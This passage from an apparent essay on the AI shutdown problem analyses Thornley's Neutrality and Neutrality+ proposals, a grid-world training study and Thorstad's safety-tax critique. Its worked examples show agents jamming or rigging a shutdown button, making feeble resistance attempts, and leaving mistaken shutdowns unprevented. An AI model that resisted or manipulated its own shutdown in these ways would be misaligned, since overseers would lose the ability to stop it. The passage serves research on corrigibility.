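An agent that maximises the average jams the button, but a neutral agent leaves it alone because jamming loses 1 unit whether or not the agent is stopped.

Neutrality does not settle the choice when one option is better given an early stop and the other is better given a late one, as with most investments. Thornley therefore derives a stronger principle, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utilities given each length, ignoring how likely each length is. In his example, the agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The designer sets the weight of each length by training the agent to be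 indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also approaches shutdown by placing conditions on preferences. It splits every act into a shutdown instruction and the rest of the act, and requires that preferences over each part not depend on preferences over the other. In the factory, the agent's views about good and bad work would then not affect whether it should stop.

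### What a late stop is evidence of

The neutral agent treats "given no stop" as ordinary conditioning, so it considers lawful days, each with its own past, rather than supposing the button unpressed despite its causes. Because it never rules out any length, it can still condition on no stop after the lamp lights, when the original factory agent would have to divide zero by zero. If it can give up 1 unit at that point to save 4, the precaution scores 9 given no stop and −1 given a stop, for a total of 8. Skipping it scores 6 and 0, for a total of 6, so the agent takes the precaution.

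But conditioning also turns the length of a trajectory into evidence. Thornley discusses an agent that would make 2 paperclips at the second step if it allowed shutdown and survived, but expects to make 10 if it resisted and survived, because surviving would then show how powerful it is. Neutrality no longer rules out resistance in this case. Thornley replies that surviving without resistance is also good news, since it suggests that people will let the agent get on with its work. He adds that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only feeble attempts, which in his example raise its chance of surviving the first shutdown from 0.1 to 0.1001. The evidence also matters less as the agent learns how powerful it is, and people can increase what it loses by resisting.

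These replies are reasonable for evidence about power, but the lottery ticket from the compensated design is harder. As before, it has a 0.1 chance of adding 10 to a working day, and the agent can give up 1 unit to have the button go down exactly when it loses. If every length counts equally, Neutrality+ gives these scores:

| Option | Given a stop | Given no stop | Total | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
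| Leave the button alone | 0 | 11 | 11 | 8.8 |
| Rig it | −1 | 19 | 18 | 1 |

So the agent rigs the button. This is managing the news again, and learning more about itself won't stop the agent from doing it, because the rigging guarantees that it wins on any day it isn't stopped. Only the last of Thornley's replies helps. The agent would leave the button alone only if rigging it used up more than 4.5 units.

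The agent will also make poor bets on its own shutdown. Suppose it values money even on days when it is stopped, and a stranger charges 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the agent stops. The ticket gains 0.6 if the agent stops and loses 0.4 otherwise, so under Neutrality+ the agent prefers to buy it, although the probability of a stop is only 0.2. Something like this was to be expected from the impossibility proof about bets, because the proof's condition of weak indifference is close to Neutrality, and an agent that satisfies that condition cannot bet sanely in every case.

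### The price of not caring how long one runs

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that either way he will be better off not paying. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection, based on James Joyce's example of a shady character who asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Refusing is foolish because you would rather pay and keep your windscreen than save the $10 and lose the windscreen. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so its reasoning contains no mistake.

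This clears the agent of inconsistency, but Thorstad's complaint is that its owners lose out, since they often do prefer the longer trajectory. His evidence comes from *Towards shutdownable agents*, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to collect coins in a small grid world where pressing a button delays shutdown. The training rewards agents for choosing different trajectory lengths about equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible within the chosen length. The agents learn to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad points out that they will still choose the short trajectory about half the time, however many coins the long one offers. He calls this loss a high *safety tax*, meaning performance given up for safety.

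The grid world overstates one part of the tax. The agent there determines the length of its run with certainty, but Thornley expects agents in real use to face uncertain lengths, and a neutral agent then has no reason to choose at random between short and long runs. The tax instead comes from mistaken shutdowns that the agent doesn't prevent. Suppose a nervous overseer mistakenly stops a working machine on half of all days, and the machine could reduce this to one day in a hundred by sending a status report that uses 0.1 units. The day is worth 5 on average without the report and 0.99 × 10 − 0.1 = 9.8 with it. The neutral agent still doesn't send the report, because for any given length of run, sending it leaves the agent 0.1 worse off.

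The designer could make status reports part of the job, and the agent would then send them for their own sake. But she would have to think of each such case in advance, and if she let the agent decide for itself which shutdowns were mistakes, she would lose the protection she wanted.

Neutrality+ also makes the agent turn down some good investments. If the investment in Thornley's example returned $1.50 instead of $3, it would score 1.5 and earning now would still score 2, so the agent would take the $1. But the agent has a 99% chance of surviving to collect, so the investment is worth about $1.49 on average. Giving the longer trajectory more weight would correct this case, but the weights are fixed in advance, like the number q in the design with the die, so they will be wrong whenever the real odds change.

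Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad thinks the evidence for widespread resistance is weak. A designer who agrees with him could use this method only for agents whose resistance would do serious damage.

### Predicting the results of an option

Each of these agents still has to work out what its options would lead to, including the ones it won't take, even though none has to suppose that the press won't happen. Thornley's theorem, for example, assumes that the agent predicts its later choices under each action it could take now. POST restricts the agent's preferences among predicted results, but not how the agent predicts them. The dispute over suppositions about the agent's own action therefore applies to a neutral agent as much as to any other.

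The bet on the past shows that this can matter. The stranger's bet was about whether the dawn and the laws entail that the agent leaves the button alone. If the agent holds the answer fixed, whichever answer it is, the bet yields 9 units more if the agent jams the button. A neutral agent that predicts with Lewis's worlds holds the answer fixed. Jamming uses up only 1 unit, so it is 8 units better given a stop and 8 units better given no stop, and Neutrality therefore requires the agent to jam the button.
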